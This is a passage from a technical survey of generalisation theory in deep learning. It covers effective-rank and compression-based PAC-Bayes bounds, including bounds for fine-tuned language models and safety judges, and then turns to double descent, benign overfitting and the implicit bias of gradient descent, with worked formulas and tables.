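Li and Xu use the features a network has learned. Each layer turns an example into a list of numbers, its feature vector, which is the input to the next layer. If the feature vectors of all the examples lie close to a 12-dimensional subspace, changing the next layer's weights in any direction outside that subspace hardly affects the outputs. The weights' components in those directions may take almost any values, so a bound need not count them.

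The effective rank is the number of directions in which the features are large enough to matter at a chosen precision ε. Let rₗ be the effective rank of the features that enter layer l, and let dₗ₋₁ and dₗ be the numbers of inputs and outputs of that layer. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and under conditions discussed below, the generalisation gap is at most

√((1/n) Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) rₗ)

The term dₗrₗ counts the weights within the occupied directions, since each of the layer's dₗ units has rₗ of them. The term dₗ₋₁rₗ accounts for specifying which directions are occupied, because a PAC-Bayes prior cannot be concentrated on the right subspace in advance. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and an effective rank of 12, the two terms add up to 98,304, compared with the layer's 16.8 million weights.

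The proof compares the trained network with its neighbours by changing one layer at a time. For two layers without activations, this uses the identity

W₂′W₁′ − W₂W₁ = W₂′(W₁′ − W₁) + (W₂′ − W₂)W₁

Each term on the right contains the change in only one layer. In the last term, the change in the second layer multiplies W₁, which produces the learned features. The identity is exact, so the argument holds for large weight changes as well as small ones.

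When later layers amplify a change, they lower the threshold above which a direction counts in the bound. If the features are very small in most directions, lowering the threshold adds only a few directions, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the amplification factor rather than in proportion to it, as the spectral bounds of the previous section do.

### Testing the measure on MNIST and CIFAR-10

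Li and Xu call their measure, including its logarithmic factors, the Riemannian dimension. They calculated it for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven had the width shown in the table. The last column divides the measure by MNIST's 60,000 training images and takes the square root, as in the bound.

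| Width | Measured gap | Spectral bound | Riemannian dimension | √(dimension/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 32.7 |
| 128 | 1.87% | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 31.9 |
| 256 | 1.91% | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁷ | 30.5 |
| 512 | 1.86% | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁷ | 29.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.15% | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁷ | 29.6 |
| 2,048 | 1.60% | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 28.8 |
| 4,096 | 2.10% | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 28.3 |

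The measure is tens of millions of times smaller than the spectral bound, and it falls as the networks get wider. The resulting bound is still vacuous: at best it is about 28, before including the theorem's unspecified constant and a further term that grows with ε.

The measure ranks the networks no better than guessing, putting only 11 of the 21 pairs in the right order. It falls at every step, but the gap has no clear trend. The spectral bound puts 13 pairs in the right order. The gaps are so similar that neither score means much, and the experiment cannot show that the measure explains why wide networks generalise.

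The reason the measure falls is also unclear. The sum Σ(dₗ + dₗ₋₁)rₗ, calculated from the effective ranks Li and Xu report for each layer, rises with width from about 15 million to 18 million, so the fall must come from the logarithmic factors, which depend on the size of the features relative to ε. Li and Xu chose ε separately for each network to minimise the whole bound, but they do not list the values in their tables. A larger ε lowers the measure, so some of the fall may simply reflect a coarser precision.

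The results for the six ResNets on CIFAR-10 look better. The measure √(dimension/n) falls from 13.3 for ResNet-20 to 7.2 for ResNet-110, whereas the VC estimates rose from 37 to 233. Li and Xu describe a "consistent downward trend", although the measure rises between ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. It correctly orders 13 of the 15 pairs of networks by gap, but the networks differ mainly in depth, and predicting a smaller gap for the deeper network gets 14 right. For ResNet-20, counting 32-bit parameters also gave a smaller bound, 7.7 compared with 13.3.

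To save memory, Li and Xu used a random projection to compress each ResNet layer's features to at most an eighth of their original dimension, which also limits the effective rank to an eighth. Every layer they list for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 is exactly at this limit, for example 2,048 out of 16,384, so the true ranks could be several times higher. The listed effective rank of the input layer is 384 for ResNet-20 and 0 for ResNet-110. Both networks received the same kind of photographs, so this difference must come mostly from the threshold.

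### The condition that remains unproved

The version of the theorem that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions on the features cannot be calculated from training data. It uses the features of the whole population of inputs as well as those of the training examples. To use the training features alone, they assume two things about every layer:

- In directions that the training features occupy, the population's features are at most a constant factor larger.
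- In all other directions, the population's features are too small to matter at precision ε, again up to a constant factor.

Both assumptions must hold for every setting of the weights within a given radius, not only for the trained network. The second would fail if some setting compressed the training examples into a few directions but spread new examples over many others. A large network that can treat its training examples differently from new ones might well have such settings. Li and Xu leave open whether ordinary regularity of the features implies the second assumption, and suggest that holding back part of the data might remove the need for it.

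Their experiments use this conditional version. They also multiply the spectral norms of the trained weights to estimate how much later layers amplify a change, but the theorem needs a limit that also holds for neighbouring weights. The values in the tables are therefore estimates of a bound, not guarantees. The experiments do show that the deeper layers of trained networks use very few directions. In the widest MNIST network, six of the seven layers with 4,096 units had an effective rank of 22 or less.

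### Bounds from the geometry of the data

Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) also try to leave the architecture out of the bound entirely in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*. They reason that a network that fits its training examples exactly, and whose output changes slowly, must be nearly right on inputs close to those examples. Their bound on the test error under squared loss is a constant times the average distance from each test example to the nearest training example. The bound does not require the training and test sets to come from the same distribution.

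In general the constant contains the product of the spectral norms of all the layers, so it has the same weakness as the norm-based bounds. Chen and colleagues remove this product only when the training examples do not outnumber the input coordinates, which would limit the training set to 784 examples for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They also assume that the training inputs are linearly independent and that no layer is wider than the one before it.

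Under these conditions, the proof constructs a network that fits the data perfectly. The first layer maps each training input linearly to its label plus a positive constant, which keeps the ReLU units active. The remaining hidden layers copy the result, and the last layer subtracts the constant. The bound does not depend on depth or width because the extra layers leave the result unchanged. The theorem does not cover the solutions that gradient descent finds, which generally use all their layers.

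The bound is hard to use even for the constructed network. The distance includes the difference between labels, so calculating it requires the test labels, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly. The constant is also at least 144 if the labels are vectors of length 1. Always predicting zero gives a squared error of 1, and the bound improves on this only if the average distance is below 1/144. Almost every test example would then have to be a near copy of a training example with the same label.

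## Bounds based on how far a network can be compressed

Compression can often shrink a trained network to a fraction of its file size with little change in its predictions. The compressed size in bits gives a bound on the generalisation gap that does not depend directly on the number of weights or their norms.

### The description-length bound

The bound for a finite class, derived earlier from Hoeffding's inequality, divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the functions. The derivation also holds for unequal shares, as long as they add up to no more than δ.

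Before seeing the data, we fix a code that writes each model h as a string of C(h) bits, where no model's string is the beginning of another's. We give model h the share δ × 2^(−C(h)). These shares add up to at most δ. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, the tosses begin with the string for h with probability 2^(−C(h)), and no sequence of tosses can begin with two models' strings, so the probabilities sum to at most 1.

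For one fixed model, the chance that the risk exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √((C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most 0.19. A million weights stored as raw 16-bit numbers take 16 million bits, which raises the bound to about 23.5. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the description fits into 284 bits, or about 35 bytes.

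The compressed size of a network does not include anything the analyst fixes before seeing the data, such as the architecture, the random seeds and the decompression program. But no code can give every model a short string, since a prefix-free code can give strings of ten bits or fewer to at most 1,024 models. The analyst builds in assumptions about the problem by choosing which models get the short strings.

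Unlike VC dimension, compressed size can differ between a network fitted to true labels and one fitted to random labels. At most 2^C models have strings of C bits or fewer, and each fits only one of the 2^n ways to label n inputs with two classes. A model that fits random labels perfectly therefore almost certainly needs about n bits. With C = n, the bound on its gap is about 0.59, and the true gap is ½. A network that fits the real labels may compress much further, which would make its bound much smaller.

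### Distributions over weights

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to distributions over models. Let P be a distribution fixed before seeing the data (the prior) and Q a distribution chosen afterwards (the posterior). Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard form. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

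E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[Rₙ(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

Here E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. If Q always returns the same model h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), which equals C(h) ln 2 when P(h) = 2^(−C(h)). The description-length bound is therefore a special case of this bound, apart from a small logarithmic term.

Spreading Q over many models reduces the number of bits needed. Suppose the prior allows 1,024 equally likely values for a weight, so that specifying one value takes ten bits. If 64 of those values work equally well and Q is uniform over them, the number needed is ln(1,024/64), or four bits. For a million such weights, the total falls from ten million bits to four million. (The PAC-Bayes proof of the spectral bound also relied on weights that tolerate noise.) The guarantee then covers the average risk of networks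 drawn from Q, not the risk of any particular one.

### From handwritten digits to language models

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy applied PAC-Bayes to networks with random weights. Their bound was non-vacuous for MNIST digits but vacuous when the labels were noise, as Wilson (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Zhou and colleagues (2019) instead based their bounds on the compressed size of the network, and these were non-vacuous on ImageNet.

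Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, so that a short list of coordinates described the whole network, and then rounded the coordinates. According to Wilson, they bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%. In 2024 they extended the method to language models. The usual loss for text has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing a little uniform guessing into each prediction.

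### Certifying a small update to a large model

Nobody knows how to compress a language model with billions of weights to a few thousand bits, but a useful change to one can be that small. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the accuracy of models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, and trained it separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries (text-to-SQL). The method has three stages:

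1. A teacher learns by reinforcement. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one a trainable product of two thin matrices.
2. A student learns to imitate the teacher. It is the same base model with only 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places, or 3,984 in all. The 16 numbers set the proportions in which to mix 16 fixed random matrices. The student writes answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token.
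3. Rounding replaces each of the 3,984 numbers with one of five values, and a compression code stores the result.

The bound holds for every update in the code, however the search found it, so only the student's rounded update counts towards C, and the teacher adds nothing. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small update directly by reinforcement, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

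Language models choose tokens at random, which complicates the proof because the distribution of answers depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewrote the sampling step. They add a separate random number, drawn from the fixed Gumbel distribution, to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary, then choose the token with the largest sum. This selects tokens with the usual probabilities, but the answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the update. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the prompts and the random numbers, neither of which depends on the model.

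With m prompts and k attempts at each, the expected accuracy falls below the measured accuracy by at most

(1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m))

where 2 ln C pays for marking the end of the code. They measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts, with 64 attempts at each, instead of on all m, which adds about 2.2 percentage points. The last column below applies the full formula, with δ = 0.05, to their published figures:

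| Domain | Prompts | Bits in the update | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The guarantees lie 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so the training provably taught the model something that carries over to new prompts. Part of what it learned may be formatting, since the base model got only about 4% of the database queries right under rules that failed any answer without the required tags.

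The bound covers only the update to a fixed pretrained model, not pretraining itself. If the four billion base weights were also counted, at 16 bits each, the bound for mathematics would exceed 200. The base model must also be independent of the prompts, which came from public collections. Some of those collections may have been in Qwen's pretraining data, a possibility Zhu and colleagues do not discuss.

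A simpler guarantee was available too. Each training stage ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so it used at most 12,800 prompts, under 3% of those that the bound counts. Had the researchers set aside 4,096 of the unused prompts as a test set, Hoeffding's inequality alone would have guaranteed accuracy to within 1.9 points. That guarantee would have placed no limit on the size of the update, and so could have covered the teacher, which was more accurate. (The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy.)

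Test sets are less attractive when labels are scarce, the case that Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) address in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They fine-tuned existing judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe, using updates even smaller than those above. In one setting, a judge with 32 layers had one trainable two-bit number per layer and one 16-bit scale shared by all layers. The whole update took 80 bits, the same as ten characters of plain text.

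By the simple formula, an 80-bit update allows a gap of 19 points on their smallest data set, which has 792 examples, and 1 point on their largest, which has 300,567. Their own formula is tighter when the error is low. Even on the smallest data set, holding out 200 examples as a test set would give a bound of 8.7 points by Hoeffding's inequality, though it would leave fewer examples for training.

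On BeaverTails, the largest data set, the bounds on the compressed judges' error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. Ordinary LoRA updates took 0.8 to 28 million bits there, and their bounds were vacuous. But the compressed judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges'. The guarantee applies to the compressed judge a developer would deploy, as long as the prompts and the model it monitors stay the same and, as with Qwen, the original judge has not seen the certification examples.

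### Including pretraining in the description

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) includes pretraining by describing how to retrain a model rather than describing its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text using a random-number generator with a known seed, and a teacher trained on real text selects one batch for the student to learn from. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution.

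Someone with the same seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only has to record the position of the selected one. This takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is close to zero when the two models agree and about ten when selecting one candidate in a thousand. Repeating the selections in order rebuilds the student exactly. The length of the code is therefore roughly the sum of these KL terms over training, regardless of how many parameters the models have.

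With 20 training tokens per parameter, the code length was about one bit per parameter, and less in larger models. The best earlier bounds for such models, by Finzi and colleagues (2025), relied on storing each weight in four bits. If c is the code length in bits per training token, multiplied by ln 2, and V is the vocabulary size, the bound on the gap in loss per token is c ln V + √(2c), plus a term for the variance of the loss. For V = 50,257, the first two terms give 0.64 at one bit per parameter and 2.03 at four bits, compared with a loss of 10.8 for uniform guessing.

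This certificate covers the student, which learned from the teacher's text, not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without producing the code, because a real encoder could need a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the disagreement. They showed that the actual length would be close to the calculated length in typical training.

### Wilson's argument that these bounds are enough

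Wilson disputes the conclusion that Zhang and colleagues drew from their random-label experiments, holding that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson argues that a very large class of functions works just as well as a small one if the learner prefers simple functions among those that fit the data, so the classical assumption that good prediction requires a small class was mistaken. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on what the model can represent.

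The simplest example is a high-degree polynomial fitted with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. The penalty keeps the higher coefficients near zero when the data lie on a straight line, but the polynomial still uses them to fit data that are noise. A well-understood model therefore reproduces the pattern in the random-label experiments. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a quadratic at every sample size.

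The description-length bound makes the argument precise. It depends on the description length of the function that training returned, not on what else the class could have fitted. The mathematical results behind it are also decades old, which supports Wilson's claim that textbooks already contained a suitable theory.

Qiu and colleagues' measurements add some support. Among models trained on the same two billion tokens, larger ones had lower test losses and lower bounds. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its parameter count stayed the same, but the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, because the code grew faster than the training loss fell.

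### Whether the bound covers the original network

A common objection is that the bound often applies to a compressed substitute rather than the original network. Bazinet and colleagues raise this objection and offer a partial remedy. The original network's risk is at most the substitute's risk plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree, as in the surrogate argument of Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy. That share can be estimated from fresh, unlabelled inputs.

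On CIFAR-10, the compressed substitute had a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%, while the original ResNet18 had a test error of 5.84% and a bound of 35.06%. The more accurate network thus has the weaker guarantee, and a tighter bound on the substitute would not change that. Because their error rates differ by about 9 points, the two networks must disagree on at least 9% of inputs, so no bound derived from this substitute could guarantee an error below about 24% for the original.

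Most of the substitute's learning also added nothing to the bound's complexity penalty. Bazinet and colleagues trained it on half of the training images and penalised only an update fitted to the other half. The best bound came from an update of about 30 bytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all. Their tightest certificate for the original network, 17.36%, used a substitute trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, which amounts to an ordinary test-set bound with no complexity penalty.

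In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) give a final guarantee for the unmodified Gemma-2B language model rather than for a substitute. The bound includes a penalty for the set of internal features that the model uses on ordinary text. It comes to 13.60 bits per token, whereas the measured loss is about 6.4 and random guessing would give 17.97. They accept that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound on the same held-out text; with their 70,000 sequences, it would add only about 0.1 bits to the measured loss. They defend the looser bound as an explanation of why the model generalises.

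### Why training finds compressible solutions

If a network fits its training data and has a short description, a compression bound implies that it will predict well on new data. But a small bound does not show that the training method favours simple functions, because the short description is an observation about the trained network. As Wilson notes, the prior in the bound need not match any preference in the training method, and a mismatch only loosens the bound.

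A shorter description does not always mean a better model. Lamb and colleagues compared five kinds of update across 40 combinations of judge, data set and loss. In 39 of them, the updates ranked in the same order by description length as by bound, which is almost automatic because length is an input to the bound. On BeaverTails, the updates with the shortest descriptions had the best bounds but higher test error than ordinary LoRA.

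Wilson attributes the compressibility of large networks to the volume of weight space that different solutions occupy. In a large network, weight settings that fit the data and tolerate small changes may vastly outnumber those that fit the data but predict badly. Tolerant settings are easier to compress because rounding the weights does little harm. Some experiments support this, including a study Wilson cites in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data, and found that such networks could predict about as well as trained ones. That would make the choice of optimiser less important, but it doesn't explain why compressible solutions would take up so much of the space. Wilson calls the apparently stronger preference for them in larger models "a fascinating open question".

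## When a network that fits its training data exactly still predicts well

In many experiments, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Classical theory predicts only the first fall and the rise. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly. Much larger models sometimes predict better than any model below the threshold. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). It also occurs in linear regression, where a short formula gives the whole curve.

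### The second descent in experiments

Belkin and colleagues began with a random-features model, a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They fitted only the output weights, by linear regression on 10,000 MNIST digits. With more than 10,000 features, many sets of output weights fit the digits exactly, and they chose the one with the smallest norm.

As the number of features increased, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve and then kept rising to a peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier did no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and the limit of infinitely many features gave the best predictor. The norm of the output weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell. With more features, there are more ways to fit the same data, and some of these need only small weights. In a one-dimensional example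 with ten data points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 random ReLU features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 features was visibly smoother. Wilson adds that models past the peak can become more compressible as they grow.

The same shape appeared when Belkin and colleagues trained both layers of a network on 4,000 digits. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, because the network had to match ten outputs for each digit. By this count, ImageNet's million or so images and thousand classes could require a billion parameters. A network can therefore have more parameters than examples and still be below the threshold. (Matching the class labels alone takes far fewer parameters than matching every output, as Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments showed.)

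Small networks were hard to train reliably, so the researchers started each network below the threshold from the weights of a smaller one. When every network started from random weights, the results varied much more, but the peak was still visible.

### Label noise, training time and extra data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in larger networks. They trained ResNet18 image networks of increasing width, up to the standard 64, for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. In some runs they replaced between 5% and 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones.

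With clean labels, the test error only levelled off around the threshold, and adding label noise turned that plateau into a peak. Noise is not essential, however, because the peak also appeared with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and in transformers that translated between languages. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the data, and that label noise makes the mismatch worse. A deterministic rule too complicated for the network to learn would be indistinguishable from noise for that network.

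Label noise, random cropping and flipping of the images, and extra training examples all make the data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. The VC dimension cannot predict where the peak will be, because it depends on neither the labels nor the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues instead define the effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They expect greater complexity to reduce test error when this number is well below or well above n, the number of training examples, but say it may increase test error when the number is close to n.

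This rule agrees with their experiments, but it is loose. They chose the cut-off for "almost no error" by rule of thumb and do not specify how far from n is far enough. Many choices of interval could fit a single peak.

Longer training also raises a network's effective complexity, so a large network can go through all the stages in one run. When a large network was trained on noisy labels, its test error fell, rose as it came close to fitting the training set, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, did best when training stopped early.

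More training data can raise the test error. Extra examples lower the error curve overall but also shift its peak towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak may end up on it. For some sizes of translation model, 18,000 training examples gave a worse test loss than 4,000. For convolutional networks of intermediate size on CIFAR-10, four times as much data made no difference to the test error.

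Most of these effects disappear if training stops at the best moment. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. They found no case in which more data hurt under optimal early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show double descent.

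### The curve for linear regression

Suppose each input has p independent features with mean zero and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ², and r² is the squared length of the true weight vector. Given n examples, least squares has a unique solution if p is at most n. If p is larger, take the solution with the smallest norm. Write g for p/n. For large n and p, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess risk as

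σ²g/(1 − g) when g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) when g > 1

With one training example and one feature, the fitted weight is y/x, which equals the true weight plus noise/x. If x is 0.01, the noise is multiplied by 100. The same thing happens at the peak in test error, where the training features vary very little in some direction and an exact fit divides the noise by that small amount.

With p features and one example, the smallest weight vector that fits is yx/‖x‖². Its noise part has squared length (noise)²/‖x‖², and ‖x‖² is about p, so noise adds only about σ²/p to the error. The extra features spread the noise over many small weights. But the fitted vector points along x, and the true weight vector has only about 1/p of its squared length in that direction, so the fit misses the rest of the signal. With n examples, the fit captures a share n/p of the signal, and the missing share gives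 the term r²(1 − 1/g).

The table gives the formulas' values for n = 100, r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 5.

| Features p | g | Lost signal | Noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The values in the table are limits for large samples. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact average error for Gaussian features. This average is close to the table's values at 50, 200 and 1,000 features, but it is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 because rare samples have enormous errors.

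The formula also covers the case where more data makes predictions worse, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With p fixed at 100, raising n from 50 to 99 increases the excess risk from 3.5 to 99. At n = 200, it is down to 1.

### Extra features alone do not help

The table shows a second descent, but the excess risk stays well above its lowest values on the classical side. Past the peak, its minimum is about 3.47, at 181 features, compared with 1 at 50 features and less than 1 with fewer than 50. As p grows further, the excess risk rises towards 5, the value for predicting zero. If σ² were at least as large as r², every exact fit past the peak would be worse than predicting zero.

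This happens because approximation error is zero at every p. The model always has exactly the features that determine the label, so a larger p only spreads the same amount of signal over more weights. In practice, however, people add features or hidden units because the smaller model leaves something out.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu analysed that case. The label depends on 100 features, the model uses p of them, and the omitted features act as additional noise. The next table applies their formulas to 40 examples with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Features enter the model in random order in one column and in order of usefulness in the other, where the squared weights fall as 1/j² for the j-th feature.

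| Features used | Excess risk, random order | Excess risk, most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 0.09 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 60 | 1.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When features are added in random order, the best model uses all 100 and is overparameterised. No model below the interpolation threshold beats predicting zero. If someone knows which features matter, 14 of them are enough, and the excess risk is about an eighth of the full model's. The large model does best here because each feature is weak and nobody can tell in advance which ones to keep. That seems a fair description of pixels, but less so of the features in a carefully designed scientific study.

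Hastie and colleagues describe a case in which adding features keeps improving prediction. The label depends on a few hidden variables, 20 in their simulations, and each observed feature is a noisy mixture of them. One feature gives little information about a hidden variable, but a thousand together allow a close estimate of it. Once the number of features p exceeds the number of training examples n, the excess risk falls steadily as p grows and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

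### Benign overfitting: where the noise goes

All the exact fits above reproduce noisy labels, and in the last case this does little harm. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when that happens for the minimum-norm solution. Inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions. Set aside the k strongest, and define two effective ranks for the remainder:

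rₖ = (sum of the remaining λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (sum of the remaining λᵢ)²/(sum of their squares)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Overfitting is benign, meaning that the excess risk tends to zero as n grows, if three ratios tend to zero:

- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small compared with n times the largest variance.
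- k*/n, so that there are few strong directions compared with the number of examples.
- n/R, with R taken at k*, so that there are many more weak directions than examples.

The prediction error added by label noise lies between two constant multiples of σ²(k*/n + n/R), so the last two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The first condition is very nearly necessary.

A data set might have 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions of variance 1 each, and a million weak directions of variance 0.00001 each. The weak directions then have a total variance of 10. The three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, so noise should add only about 1% of σ² to the risk, up to constants.

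In this example, the weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10 and is nearly at right angles to the weak part of every other input. To fit an error ε in one label, the fit adds a small multiple of that input's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction for a new input by only about 0.001ε, because the two weak parts are nearly at right angles. A thousand such changes with random signs have a combined variance of 0.001σ², which is (n/R)σ².

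The minimum-norm solution favours the strong directions because it can fit the data along them with small weights. Each has a total variance of 1,000 across the training set, against 10 for the weak part of any one input, so the solution assigns about 99% of a strong signal to the right weights. It almost entirely loses any signal in the weak directions.

The conditions fail in several recognisable ways:

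- If all directions are equally strong, r₀ equals p, which must exceed n for an exact fit. This is the earlier table at p = 1,000, where the noise did little damage but 90% of the signal was lost.
- If the variances fall as 1/k², rₖ is about k, so k* is of order n. There are never enough weak directions of similar size, and the damage from noise doesn't go away however much data there is.
- If the weak directions are only about as numerous as the examples, n/R stays large.
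- If the weak variances are exponentially small, too many of the stronger directions stand out above them, and the fit uses those to absorb noise.

For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, overfitting is benign only under very narrow conditions. If the variance in the kth direction is 1/(k^α log^β k), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Many more patterns of variance allow benign overfitting when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n, which suggests that benign overfitting is typical of large but finite problems.

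*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) reaches similar conditions using uniform convergence, an approach that Nagarajan and Kolter's example had seemed to rule out. It applies uniform convergence only to weight vectors that fit the training data exactly and have a limited norm. In the example above, if the true weight vector has length 1 and σ = 1, fitting the noise requires a norm of about 11. The resulting bound on the risk is about (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21, up to factors close to 1, compared with a Bayes error of 1. This norm-based bound is valid and informative for an exact fit to noisy labels, although it applies to a linear model with Gaussian inputs rather than a network.

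Overfitting in networks is not always benign: in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, test error rose with the share of random labels.

### What gradient descent chooses

In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with label 5, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it. Every gradient step is a multiple of x, so gradient descent from zero can only reach multiples of (2, 1). The only multiple that fits is (2, 1) itself, which is also the shortest solution. If training had started at (0, 5), it would have stayed there because those weights already fit, even though they are more than twice as long.

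Hastie and colleagues state the general result that gradient descent, started from zero with a small enough step size, converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution. The bias towards this solution is implicit because the loss function has no norm term.

In some very wide networks, the weights hardly move from their starting values during training, so the output is close to linear in the change of the weights. Gradient descent then picks the solution nearest the start, and the results for linear models apply approximately. This approximation leaves out feature learning, which happens in most practical networks as they train. Hastie and colleagues describe the question of which solutions gradient methods favour in fully non-linear models as broadly open.

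Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, do allow the features to change. They start from the fact that training affects test predictions only by changing the weights. Suppose two identical photographs have the labels 1 and −1. Once the network outputs 0 for both, their gradients cancel. The label noise remains as training error, but it no longer changes the weights, so it cannot affect any other prediction. Litman and Guo prove that no pattern of training errors can affect test predictions if it never changes the weights.

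They also prove that, under squared loss, a single linear map determines the changes in test predictions from the changes in training predictions. In their experiment, the map's output had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual test changes and a relative error of 0.165, even though the network was well outside the range of the linear approximation. This is good support for the algebra. But calculating the map requires the whole training path and the network's sensitivities at the test inputs, so it explains test predictions after training rather than forecasting whether they will be right. And a network that has fitted every noisy label generally has no training error left in which noise could remain without harming test predictions, so the cancellation argument applies more to noise that training leaves unfitted.

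The size of the random batches used in training also influences which solution the network reaches. Johannsen (2026) compared small and large batches on standard image sets in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Small batches led to lower test error and flatter solutions, in which changes to the weights raise the loss more slowly. The sharpest curvature differed by a factor of 11.8 and generalisation by 1.61 percentage points. Batch size could affect both flatness and test error, so this doesn't establish that flatness caused the lower error. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* that other work has found flat solutions that predict badly and sharp ones that predict well.

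### Regularisation removes the peak

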